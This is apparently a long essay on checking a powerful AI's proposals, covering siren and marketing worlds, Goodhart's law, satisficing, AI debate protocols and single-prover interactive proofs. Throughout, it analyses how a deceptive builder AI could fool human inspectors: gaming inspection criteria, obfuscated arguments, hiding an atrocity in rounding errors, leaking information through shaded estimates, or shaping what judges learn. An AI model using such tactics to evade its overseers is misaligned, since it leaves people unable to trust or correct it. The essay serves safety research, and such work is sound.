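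The objection succeeds against anyone who would use the judge as a reason to put off choosing a goal. If every goal the team can think of is bad, a perfect judge will stop every launch, and the team will still need a good goal. The off switch could still be useful, and the essay doesn't deny this. It compares the switch to a seatbelt, which helps a sensible driver but endangers one who thinks it makes crashes harmless. It adds that brakes can be harmful if they save a driver from crashing on the way to somewhere much worse than a crash. Similarly, a judge who catches botched launches might give a team time to achieve a terrible goal exactly as intended. How much this matters depends on how bad the botched launches would have been, and the essay accepts that some could also have been worse than extinction.

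### Siren worlds

All this is harder if the outcome was chosen to win the judge's approval. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagines an evil superintelligence whose makers have confined it so well that it can only propose worlds. It has to present each one honestly for inspection, and if people approve a world, they get exactly that world. The AI can do harm only by choosing which worlds to propose.

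Armstrong argues that this is enough to make the AI design a *siren world*, which passes inspection while hiding very bad features. The *inspection criteria* are everything the checkers use to judge a world, including their values, tests, measures and habits of following up. If they usually ask the neighbours when somebody seems nervous, the AI can prepare the neighbours. The world doesn't have to look perfect either. Armstrong imagines one that seems strange and frightening at first, with a hint of something worth understanding. As the inspector investigates, she finds support for ideas about the good life that she had only half worked out. Whenever she has a doubt, she soon finds a satisfying answer. By the time she approves the world, she thinks studying it has made her wiser.

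The argument relies on the inspection criteria being much simpler than a universe. Even if the checkers could write a billion pages about a world of ten billion people, at 2,000 characters per page, they would have only 200 characters per person, and an enormous number of different worlds would fit that description.

This doesn't quite prove that any of those worlds is terrible. Checking a sudoku is also simple, but no wrong grid can pass because the rules fully define a correct one. Armstrong allows for this by making an exception for inspection criteria that are perfect and already include a solution to the problem of what is valuable. But checkers with such criteria would have solved most of the problem before the inspection began. Without such criteria, it seems very likely that at least one terrible world would pass.

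If siren worlds are possible, we could end up with one even without an evil AI. Suppose a program goes through every possible world and picks the one that the inspection criteria rate highest. It could pick a siren world without any intent to deceive, because its list includes all of them and they score well on those criteria. The SmartVault's search for footage that people will like can go wrong in the same way.

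Siren worlds may be rare among the worlds that impress inspectors, because a siren world has to contain both the suffering and the means of hiding it. Someone who is being tortured and has to look happy needs much more machinery around her than someone who is happy. Armstrong therefore accepts that good worlds may outnumber siren worlds, but he thinks an unconstrained search would still be likely to go wrong, because there is another kind of world that needs no hidden suffering.

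### Marketing worlds

A *marketing world* is one selected for how well it impresses inspectors. It may contain little that is good, even if it contains nothing evil. For example, its people might spend all day saying they are happy if inspectors find that convincing, though people who are really happy don't do this.

Armstrong compares two superintelligences. One looks after happy people without controlling what they do. The other controls a world of puppets that look human to outside observers. An observer ranks the two worlds on a scale that both superintelligences know about. Suppose the scale is the share of people who tell a visitor that they are content. All the puppets say they are, but only 97% of the free people do, because some have just quarrelled with a sibling or lost a parent. If the observer finds 100% suspicious and would be most impressed by 97%, the second superintelligence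 will make 3% of its puppets complain. The free world can score as well as the puppet world only by luck, or if its superintelligence starts to control people.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The measure here is the entire inspection, so Armstrong thinks adding more stages to it would not solve the problem. If the checkers rely on a summary, the search will find worlds that do well in the summary. If they add automated checks and a brief look by a person, it will find worlds that do well at all three.

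More checks still help against a builder that is not designing worlds to pass them. If three independent checks each catch 90% of bad worlds, only one bad world in a thousand will get through. But a builder that can run the checks itself could make a thousand bad designs and expect one to pass. With twelve such checks it would need a trillion designs, which could stop a builder that had to try them at random. A superintelligent builder, however, could work out what each check tests for and design a bad world to pass it.

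### How much of a high score is goodness?

We can calculate what happens when somebody picks the world that looks best in an imperfect inspection. Let *V* be how good a world is and *X* be how much the inspectors overrate it (negative if they underrate it). They see only the score, *S* = *V* + *X*. Suppose first that *V* and *X* are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

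The sum of the two then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of a million draws from a standard normal distribution is about 4.86 on average, so the best-looking of a million worlds has a score of about 4.86 × 1.41, or 6.9. Since *V* and *X* follow the same distribution, neither is likely to have contributed more to the score than the other, and so

$$E[V \mid S=s]=\frac{s}{2}.$$

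The expected goodness of the winning world is therefore about 3.4. It would be about 4.9 if the inspectors made no mistakes, so their errors lower it by about 1.5, but the winner is still far better than average. Expected goodness rises with the number of worlds searched, from about 2.3 for a thousand to about 4.3 for a billion.

Now suppose that the inspectors occasionally make enormous mistakes. For any *x* of at least 1, let the chance that they overrate a world by more than *x* be

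$$P(X>x)=\frac{1}{2x^2},$$

and let the chance that they underrate it by more than *x* be the same. They would overrate one world in 200 by more than 10 points, which practically never happens with a normal distribution. Among a million worlds, the largest overrating would typically be about 850 points. The winner's score would then be about 850 too, of which its expected goodness would be about 0.004. *Almost none of the score is goodness.*

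A score of 850 could mean that the world is average and the inspectors overrated it by 850, or that it is one point better than average and they overrated it by 849. With this distribution, the two errors are almost equally likely, so the score gives almost no reason to think that the world is better than average. With normally distributed errors and a score of 6.9, an error of 5.9 is about 600 times as likely as an error of 6.9, so the score is strong evidence that the world is good.

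A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. When misjudgment is independent of goodness and heavy-tailed, with a much heavier tail than goodness has, the expected goodness of the highest scorers falls back to the average as the score rises. Goodhart's law is then catastrophic, because searching for higher scores eventually achieves nothing. If the chance of a large misjudgment falls faster than exponentially, as it does with a normal distribution, a higher score always means more expected goodness, as long as better worlds exist.

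If goodness and misjudgment followed the same heavy-tailed distribution, half the winning score would be goodness again. So it matters whether extremely good worlds are more common than extremely misleading ones. A commenter on Armstrong's argument gave a reason to expect more of the misleading ones. As a world gets closer to perfect, it becomes harder to add more good to it, but no harder to exploit a human bias that makes people overestimate it, so the search will increasingly favour worlds that exploit the bias. This is an intuition, and nobody has measured either tail for worlds.

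Even in the heavy-tailed example, the winner is never worse than average. How bad an average result is depends on what the search covers. The average plan by a group of thoughtful people might be acceptable, but the average arrangement of matter would contain no life. The winner can be worse than average only if being good conflicts with looking good, as with the puppets, whose makers gain points by removing people's freedom.

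### Stopping the search early

Armstrong's main remedy is to search less by *satisficing*, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. He first suggested choosing at random among acceptable worlds, or picking the best of a limited number of random worlds. A commenter suggested going through worlds and accepting the first one that passes, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than ranking a limited sample.

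The difference is large in the two examples above. Suppose that the inspectors accept the first world with a score above 4. With normal errors they would have to look at about 430 worlds, and with heavy-tailed errors only about 25. The expected goodness of the world they choose is:

| Rule | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking of a million worlds | 3.4 | 0.004 |
| First world to score above 4 | 2.2 | 0.65 |

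Stopping early leads to a worse world than looking for the highest score when large errors are rare, but a much better one when they are common, although 0.65 is still not very good.

Armstrong used made-up numbers to show how a limited search could avoid siren and marketing worlds. Suppose one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A random sample of 10^102 worlds would contain about a hundred acceptable ones on average, with only one chance in 10^18 of containing a siren or marketing world. A sample of 10^120 worlds would have a 63% chance of containing at least one siren or marketing world, which would score higher than all the acceptable ones. If the checkers took the first world that passed, the chance of choosing a siren or marketing world would be about one in 10^20, however many worlds they had to check.

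A commenter objected that a narrower search need not contain a higher share of good worlds. If we divide a large set of worlds into small pieces, the pieces will on average have the same share of good worlds as the whole set. Armstrong replied that he cared less about the share than about whether the search contained even one siren or marketing world, because that world would get the highest score. This answers the objection if the checker picks the top-scoring world, but not if she takes the first world that passes, because her chance of choosing well then depends entirely on what share of the passing worlds are good. That share is high in Armstrong's example only because he assumed it.

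The commenter then asked why a world that does extremely well on the inspection criteria should be any worse than other acceptable worlds. The best-looking world may well not be the best one, but that doesn't make it below average. If looking good and being good were unrelated among acceptable worlds, picking the best-looking one would be like picking one at random. This is correct, and the heavy-tailed example comes close to it. Armstrong therefore needs the puppets, or something like them, to show that trying harder to make a world look good makes it worse.

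Armstrong also suggested choosing among a small number of realistic futures. Suppose people face 25 important yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to support a particular charity or buy a particular stock. The 2^25 combinations of answers give 33,554,432 possible futures. He thought that so few futures were unlikely to include a marketing world. He also thought that, because the decisions matter, these futures were much more likely to include an acceptable one than the same number of worlds picked at random.

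This is a tiny number compared with all possible worlds, but it's more than 33 times the million worlds in the selection example. If inspectors judged these futures with the same heavy-tailed errors, the largest overrating would typically be about 4,900 points, and the winner's score would be an even less reliable guide to how good that future is. Armstrong's 33 million futures are safer to choose from because they are ordinary, not because they are few. Giving money to a different charity, for example, wouldn't produce a planet of convincing puppets. The commenter made the related point that realistic futures already reflect human values to some extent, because people with those values help to bring them about.

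Armstrong attached a condition to this remedy. Some of the 25 decisions could be about which AIs to switch on, and those AIs must not be trying to do well on the inspection criteria. That is very hard to guarantee with a superintelligent builder. The Last Judge sees at most three futures, but the builder may have considered a trillion designs before showing her the first. If it picked the one she was most likely to approve, her three tries come after a very large search for her approval. If it picked the one it thought best and ignored her tastes, her approval is much stronger evidence that the future is good. The two searches might find the same design, and even if they find different ones, she can't tell from the picture on her screen which search produced it.

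## Can a debate between two AIs let a weaker judge find the truth?

In an AI debate, two AIs argue about a claim and a weaker judge decides which one won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AIs on questions too hard for people to judge alone. One debater wins only if the other loses, so a debater that might otherwise keep quiet about a catastrophe would win by reporting it.

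### One line of argument

In one example from the 2018 proposal for debate, two AIs called Alice and Bob advise somebody who is choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bob only had to show that Bali is better than Alaska.

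The arguments for and against every destination would form an enormous tree, but the judge hears only one path through it. If both debaters choose the strongest reply they can find at each step, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treated as something to test in each setting.

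The same method can settle a count too large for any judge to make. Suppose Alice speaks for the builder and claims that exactly 9.9 billion of the world's ten billion people are content. Bob disagrees, so Alice divides the population into two halves and gives a count for each. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If they do and the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too. Bob picks a half whose count is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After 34 divisions one person is left, and the judge visits her to see whether she is content. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting the prime numbers below some very large number, where the judge finishes by testing a single number.

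They also proved a general result. With perfect play, a debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class that includes whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. Let *H* be a quick procedure that the judge follows at the end of the debate. Alice's answer to a question *q* is right if

$$\exists x_1\,\forall y_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall y_2\cdots\; H(q,x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\ldots)=1.$$

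This means that Alice can make a first statement and then answer each of Bob's replies, whatever they are, so that the judge ends up accepting. A judge who checks only a single answer can settle only the questions in NP, where every "yes" has a short witness that the judge can check.

Debates about forecasts can work in a similar way. If Alice and Bob disagree about how a simulated world will look in a century, they can compare their predictions for its state after fifty years, then after twenty-five or seventy-five, and keep halving the interval. After 32 halvings they are arguing about what happens in a single second. This version works only if the simulation has no randomness, so it doesn't settle whether a real world will stay good.

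A judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a yes-or-no calculation made of *s* simple steps, each combining two earlier bits. One debater writes down the result of every step, the other points to one it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 53 bits for a calculation with a thousand trillion steps.

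However, these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. At each of the 34 steps, Bob has to know which half of the remaining population Alice has miscounted. If she miscounted just one person and he has to guess, he will almost certainly end up at the wrong house. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as analogies only, and did not expect real machine-learning systems to reach all of PSPACE.

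### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates with human debaters and human judges. Barnes and Christiano fixed several problems by changing the rules. For example, debaters could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers added *cross-examination*, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater that was saved earlier and has no knowledge of what was said afterward. But they found no fix for the *obfuscated argument*, a false argument with a flaw that neither the judge nor an equally strong opponent can find with reasonable effort.

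For example, suppose Alice claims that 8,633, which is 89 × 97, is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of 8,633 into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can search until he finds 89, then point to the range that contains it.

Now suppose Alice makes the same claim about RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Both debaters know she is lying, because a quick test shows that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. She halves the range of possible factors about 1,024 times, and each time only one of the halves contains the factor. Bob can't tell which, because if he could, he could factor the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. If he guesses every time, his chance of reaching the factor is about one in a 309-digit number.

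Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They were more worried about ordinary physics questions, such as one about icebergs, for which they could write obfuscated arguments that they couldn't tell apart from honest ones. To write one, you choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. You argue for that subclaim, use it to support your answer, and repeat. After many rounds, either your answer was right or you have a collection of false claims to build on, even if you don't know which they are.

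A builder could do this with a world. Suppose Alice argues in 10,000 steps that nobody is held against their will, covering how the builder runs transport, hospitals, schools and so on. One step is false, and the conclusion depends on every step. Bob has seen many worlds and is confident from experience that this one contains prisoners, but he can't say which step is wrong. A judge who checks twenty steps at random has a 0.2% chance of finding the false one.

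If the world really were free of prisoners, an honest Alice might also need 10,000 steps, and a dishonest Bob could claim that one of them was wrong but that he didn't know which. The judge would hear much the same debate whether or not Alice was honest, because almost every step of her argument would be correct even if she were lying.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions that they have the resources to verify. Debaters can verify an argument if it is small enough to search for flaws, or if it fails only when many steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions lack such an argument. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in something without being able to write down steps that a layperson could check.

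### Writing out every step

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, showed that this can work with debaters that have limited computing power. In their basic protocol, Bob points to a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks it. The debate is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge has very little to do. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

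The proof assumes a *human-judgment oracle*, meaning that a human answer to a small question is available on request and counts as correct. The debaters can consult the oracle too, and this represents an AI predicting what a person would say. Bob can therefore read the argument one step at a time, predict the human verdict on each step, and stop at the first one Alice got wrong.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, which explains this work, gives the example of Robert Moses. He held no elected office but drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the New York legislators who passed them didn't realise how much. A legislator might miss such a phrase in a long bill, but an opponent as skilled as Moses could point it out, and a judge would then only need to read that sentence.

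This works well for a bill because the whole text is there. But a builder might reach its conclusions through shortcuts that people can't follow, and a thousand of its steps might become many billions when it writes them out for a human judge. If Alice gives only the short version and expands whichever step Bob disputes, the obfuscation problem returns, because she can answer a thousand hard questions and get one wrong without either debater knowing which. Bob would then have to go through the expanded version of every answer to find the error.

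The protocol also needs many more human judgments if the judges disagree with one another. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because she expects three quarters of human raters to say it is clearly flawed. If Bob objects, raters vote on the study, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her estimate. The number of votes doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but the published rules would require about 20 million on a single disputed step, even if a one-point error in every estimate could move the final probability by no more than one point. The proof only requires the number to be fixed, so someone could probably reduce it a lot.

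Because Alice's estimates only have to be "close enough", she can also usually shade one by a little less than one part in 600 in the same case without losing. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a debater could use such small shifts to convey information about something that isn't under debate. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while the verdict stays correct. A builder could therefore win a debate about hospitals honestly and still use it to influence what the judge thinks about schools.

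### Putting a probability on each subclaim

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, lets Alice split up a claim without writing out the whole argument. The first version had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined a stable argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected proof.

Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob now gives a probability that each one is true instead of having to find the flaw. She then picks a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and earns a reward that depends on the size of his error. Suppose she gives 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob says 99% for every one. Whichever she picks is almost certainly true, so he is wrong by only one percentage point. If she obfuscates again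 in the next round, his error falls to about a hundredth of a point, so obfuscation earns her almost nothing.

But a dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If all 100 subclaims are true and she needs every one, he can say that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. If he were right, her whole claim would be false, yet the probability he gives each subclaim is only one percentage point off. Honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one that small changes in these probabilities can't overturn. The researchers chose to have the protocol reject unstable arguments, even correct ones, because it can't distinguish the correct ones from the false ones.

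Alice also has to commit to her strategy first, because Bob's winning strategy depends on hers. The upper bound on the computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q) for *q* subclaims. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than 10^89 for 99. The guarantee against false claims holds only on average over many questions. This may be fine for training an AI on a million questions, but it doesn't rule out a false claim about the one world people are judging.

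### Sampling instead of searching

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. It works like this:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true.
2. She splits it into subclaims and says which of those are true. Everybody has already agreed on a rule for combining the answers, such as a majority vote, and under that rule her answers must support what she said about the main claim.
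3. Bob checks how sensitive the verdict is to errors in her answers. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, and they repeat the process with that subclaim.
4. After an agreed number of levels, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on some question support her, and says that 66 of them do. A majority is 50. If she is lying, at most 49 papers support her, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, and his chance of catching a false answer is at least 17 in 66, which is slightly more than one in four. For any large number of papers, if two thirds are supposed to agree and no more than half do, at least a sixth of all the papers are false answers, and

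$$\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac14.$$

It doesn't matter if neither debater knows *which* papers are wrong, so Alice gains nothing from obfuscation here.

If Alice claims that 50 of the 99 papers support her, one false answer among those 50 would overturn her majority. Bob has only a one in 50 chance of picking it, and he would have to check all 50 to be certain of finding it. The protocol lets him object to the claim instead, and Alice loses.

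### How sensitive is an argument?

The protocol measures this with *fractional block sensitivity*. A block is a set of Alice's answers, and it is sensitive if changing all of them would change the verdict. When she says that 66 of 99 papers support her, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block. At most three such blocks can exist without sharing a paper, because three use 51 papers and the remaining 15 are too few for a fourth.

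The fractional version lets blocks overlap. Every sensitive block gets a weight, and for each answer, the blocks containing it may have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that all the blocks together can have. In this example it is 66/17, or about 3.88. If *f* is the rule for combining answers, *z* is the list of answers Alice gave, and *w_B* is the weight of a sensitive block *B*, then

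$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f)=\max\sum_B w_B,\qquad w_B\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{B\ni i}w_B\le 1\ \text{ for every answer } i.$$

A standard result about problems of this kind, called duality, gives a second way to get the same number. Put a weight *t_i* on each answer instead, so that the answers in every sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1, and make the overall total as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f)=\min\sum_i t_i,\qquad t_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

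Bob uses these second weights to choose which answer to check, picking each with a probability proportional to its weight. In the example, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 have none. If Alice lied about the main claim, correcting all her false answers would change the verdict, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their total weight is at least 1, so Bob's chance of picking one of them is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

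The agreed limit on sensitivity, ρ, determines which claims Alice can defend. If she says that *k* of the 99 papers support her, the sensitivity is *k*/(*k* − 49). With a limit of 4, she needs at least 66 papers. If the true number is 60, she is right that most papers support her, but she still loses unless she can find a less sensitive argument for it. A limit of 10 would let her win with as few as 55, but Bob would then be less likely to catch her when she lies.

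Alice is certain to win if she is honest, can answer every subclaim that might come up, and can always split it within the limit. This protocol also avoids some of the drawbacks of prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to each question separately, and Bob's instructions are the same whatever Alice does. Bob still has to work out the probabilities, which is easy for a majority vote but could be very hard for a complicated rule, so the debaters need to agree on a simple rule.

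### Three levels of 99

Suppose each claim splits into 99 subclaims, the limit is 4, and there are three levels before a person judges. The full tree ends in 99³ = 970,299 small questions. If Alice lied at the start, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false answer at the first level. If he does, she now has to defend that answer, and he has the same chance again at each of the next two levels. A single run therefore catches her with a probability of at least

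$$\left(\frac14\right)^3=\frac1{64}.$$

One run is weak evidence, but the judge can ask for more runs. The chance that Alice survives *n* runs is at most (63/64)^*n*, which falls below 5% after 191 runs. Each run ends with one human judgment, so 191 judgments replace nearly a million. After 878 runs, the chance of missing the lie is at most one in a million.

The number of runs the judge needs grows quickly with the number of levels. With ten levels, each run has only about a one-in-a-million chance of catching a lie, so the judge would need 3.1 million runs to be 95% sure of catching it. This is far less work than checking all of the roughly 9 × 10^19 questions at the bottom of the full tree, but it is still a lot for the people answering.

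### Could a cleverer protocol do better?

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can use people only by asking them questions. Suppose every split in a tree with *d* levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and each question at the bottom is different. Let *m* be the number of questions that Bob and the judge ask between them. If they are to be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε whether or not Alice is lying, then

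$$m\ge(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d.$$

With three levels, a sensitivity of 4 and a 5% chance of error, at least 58 questions are needed, and the protocol uses 191. Both numbers grow in proportion to ρ^*d*, so a better design could reduce the number of questions only by a constant factor.

To see why, imagine two worlds that differ only in a few answers, just enough to change the verdict. Someone who knows how the checkers choose their questions can put the differences where the checkers are least likely to look. The two worlds look the same to the checkers until they ask about one of those answers. If they ask *m* questions, their chance of noticing a difference is at most *m*/ρ^*d*.

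The proof treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that the checkers can put questions to it but can't see how it arrives at an answer. For mathematical claims, researchers have much stronger methods that work by examining the computation itself. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods could carry over to human judgment, because somebody would have to read the "code" that produces a person's verdicts. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about how those verdicts fit together could help. (*How to Avoid Debate* uses assumptions of this kind to check a single AI without an opponent.)

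### One hidden atrocity

Suppose the builder's world has 99 regions, each with 99 districts, each with 99 neighbourhoods. There are then 970,299 neighbourhoods, with about 10,300 people in each. Alice claims that nothing terrible is hidden in any of them. One hidden atrocity would make this false, so every answer is a sensitive block by itself, and the sensitivity is 99 at each level. *No claim with 99 subclaims can be more sensitive than that.*

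With a limit of 4, Bob objects and Alice loses immediately, even if the world has no atrocities. If the judge raises the limit to 99 to let her continue, only one run in 970,299 will find a single bad neighbourhood. The lower bound also rules out a shortcut, because Bob and the judge would have to ask about 873,000 questions, a number equal to 90% of the neighbourhoods, to be right 95% of the time.

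An atrocity would be easier to detect if it left traces in many places. A sealed facility holding ten thousand prisoners needs food, power and guards, so hiding it means giving false answers about those too. If hiding it made a quarter of all the answers false, a few random checks would probably expose it. But food for ten thousand people is one millionth of the food for ten billion, and a builder that runs the whole supply system could hide that amount in rounding errors.

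If Bob knows where the facility is, he could name the place in an ordinary debate and win with a single visit. Doubly-efficient debate uses this, because the judge needs only one look even if Bob has to search every neighbourhood himself. A powerful AI might be able to search them all if it could predict what a visitor would find in each one. It is much less likely to succeed if the builder designed the facility to escape Bob's search, or controls the records he has to search.

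Sampling works much better for the claim "most regions are doing well". Suppose a region counts as doing well if enough of its districts are, and a district counts as doing well if enough of its neighbourhoods are. The table shows what happens under four rules if, wherever Bob looks, Alice says that all 99 parts are doing well.

| Parts that must be doing well, at each level | Smallest share of neighbourhoods doing well | Sensitivity at each level | Runs to catch a lie with 95% probability |
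|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 of 99 | 13% | 1.98 | 22 |
| 90 of 99 | 75% | 9.9 | 2,906 |
| 95 of 99 | 88% | 19.8 | 23,253 |
| 99 of 99 | 100% | 99 | about 2.9 million |

Majority voting needs very few checks, but it doesn't establish much. Even if most regions, most districts in those regions and most neighbourhoods in those districts were doing well, 87% of all neighbourhoods could still not be. Requiring 90 of 99 gives a much stronger result for 2,906 visits, or about three for each of a thousand checkers. At 99 of 99, it would be quicker to visit every neighbourhood than to do the runs.

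If a visitor can judge a neighbourhood by looking around, the checkers can estimate how many neighbourhoods are doing well by visiting a random sample, and they don't need a debate. Debate is more useful when each judgment needs further argument, such as whether a neighbourhood's water supply is safe. A visitor can't see that, but she may be able to judge a single laboratory test or inspection report.

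### When the judge is wrong

All this assumes that the judge gets the small questions right. The protocol by Li and colleagues defines the correct answer to a question at the bottom of the tree as whatever the human-judgment oracle returns, so the judge can't be wrong about it. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real human judgment is fallible, but they leave open whether debate can still work if the oracle is wrong about a limited set of questions, or about a random selection of them.

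A judge's unpredictable mistakes can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose she would win every run with a perfect judge, but the actual judge wrongly rules against her 1% of the time. If one loss means rejection, her chance of surviving 191 runs is about 15%. The judge could allow her a few losses, but a liar may lose only one run in 64, so telling a liar from an honest Alice would take many more runs.

The judge's mistakes don't make Alice lose if she can predict them. Suppose a woman is frightened of the builder, but nearly every visitor would say she seems content. Alice wins by saying the woman is content, and Bob loses if he says she is afraid. Under the theorem's assumptions, Alice's answer counts as the honest one. If the builder ran the schools where the judges learned what contentment looks like, it could change the correct answer by changing what the schools taught, and that wouldn't count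 as cheating under any of these protocols.

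## Can a person check a single AI by questions and random samples?

A debate needs a second AI that is about as capable as the builder and has a reason to expose it. If there is only one superintelligence, or if there are two and they cooperate, the checkers have to question the builder without another AI's help. An *interactive proof* with one prover suits this situation. A strong prover makes a claim and answers questions from a much weaker verifier, who then accepts or rejects the claim. No opponent points out errors, so the verifier relies on the prover not knowing in advance what she will ask.

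### Questions the builder can't prepare for

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Suppose the builder says that the matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, each with a thousand rows and columns. Multiplying *A* by *B* in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much quicker way to check the claim. The checker tosses a coin a thousand times to make a random list *t* of zeros and ones. She multiplies *B* by *t*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the answer with *C* times *t*. This takes about three million multiplications.

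Here is a small example in which the last number in *C* should be 50:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

If her coins give (1, 1), multiplying by *B* gives (11, 15), and multiplying that by *A* gives (41, 93). But multiplying (1, 1) by *C* gives (41, 94), so she has caught the error. She also catches it with (0, 1), but misses it with (1, 0) and (0, 0), because a zero in the second place leaves out the column that contains the error.

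A wrong *C* of any size passes with at most half of the possible lists. If a column of *C* contains a wrong number, the lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in that column's place. Switching that place adds or removes the error, so if *C* passes with one list in a pair, it fails with the other. The chance that a wrong *C* passes with 20 new lists in a row is less than one in a million.

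The builder has to hand over *C* before the checker tosses her coins. If the builder knew that she would use (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the builder can't predict how the coins will land by doing calculations about matrices.

If the verifier can ask many rounds of questions, a single prover can convince her of the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches with two AIs. The verifier turns the claim into polynomials, which are formulas such as *x*² or 3*x* − 2, and tests them at random numbers. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points. For example, *x*² and 3*x* − 2 agree only when *x* is 1 or 2. If she picks a random whole number up to a trillion, a false formula will almost certainly give the wrong value.

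### When the answer depends on people's judgment

This method breaks down if part of the computation is a human judgment. Suppose we write 1 for safe water and 0 for unsafe water. A visitor can judge a neighbourhood with either value, but the proof could require her verdict on a neighbourhood where the value is 48,271, and nobody knows what that would mean.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi look for cases where one prover is enough. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no single-prover proof works for all computations that rely on outside judgments. For example, suppose the builder claims that the number of contented people in the world is even. One false answer among ten billion would reverse the result, so the checker would need to confirm all ten billion.

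The first case that Chen, Kalai and Xi can handle is a *robust* computation, where changing up to some fraction ε of the human answers can never change the result. For example, a claim about whether most of a million people are content is robust with ε = 5% if the true count is always well over 50,000 away from half. One of their protocols works like this:

1. The builder goes through the whole computation and lists every question it would put to a person, along with the answer. It sends the checker a short fingerprint of the list.
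2. It gives a cryptographic proof that it has a list with this fingerprint, and that the answers on the list lead to the result it claims.
3. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random and the builder reveals them. The fingerprint lets her confirm that they are the original entries.
4. A person answers those questions. If any answer differs from the builder's, the checker rejects the claim.

If the claim is false, more than 5% of the answers on the list must also be false, because fewer false answers could not have changed the result. The chance that 40 randomly chosen answers are all correct is then at most 13%, however long the list is.

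The fingerprint protects the checker only if the builder can't break the cryptography, and a superintelligence might be able to. If the builder could find two lists with the same fingerprint, it could choose what an entry contained after learning which ones the checker had picked. Other versions of the protocol work even if the builder has unlimited computing power, but the work the checker's computer must do in them grows with the number of judgments on the list.

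Later questions may also depend on earlier answers. Suppose a person first asks whether people in this world are free, and uses the answer to choose the next million questions. If the builder lies only in the first answer, the conclusion could be wrong even if every later answer is correct. This inquiry isn't robust to even one false answer in a million.

Chen, Kalai and Xi think robustness is a natural thing to ask for when people are the judges. People make mistakes, so a result that a few mistakes could reverse doesn't mean much. They suggest making a task more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps against careless visitors, but not much against a builder with something to hide. If one visitor judges each of 970,299 neighbourhoods, a single false answer is enough to hide an atrocity. If nine visitors judge each one, the builder needs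 five false answers, but there are now 8.7 million in total. The false share has fallen from one in 970,299 to about one in 1.7 million, so it is even harder to find by sampling. And "nobody is being tortured" means a great deal, although one answer could reverse it. (The fractional block sensitivity in Li and colleagues' debate protocol measures a similar weakness.)

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, also restricts itself to robust computations.

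### Checking everything with one question

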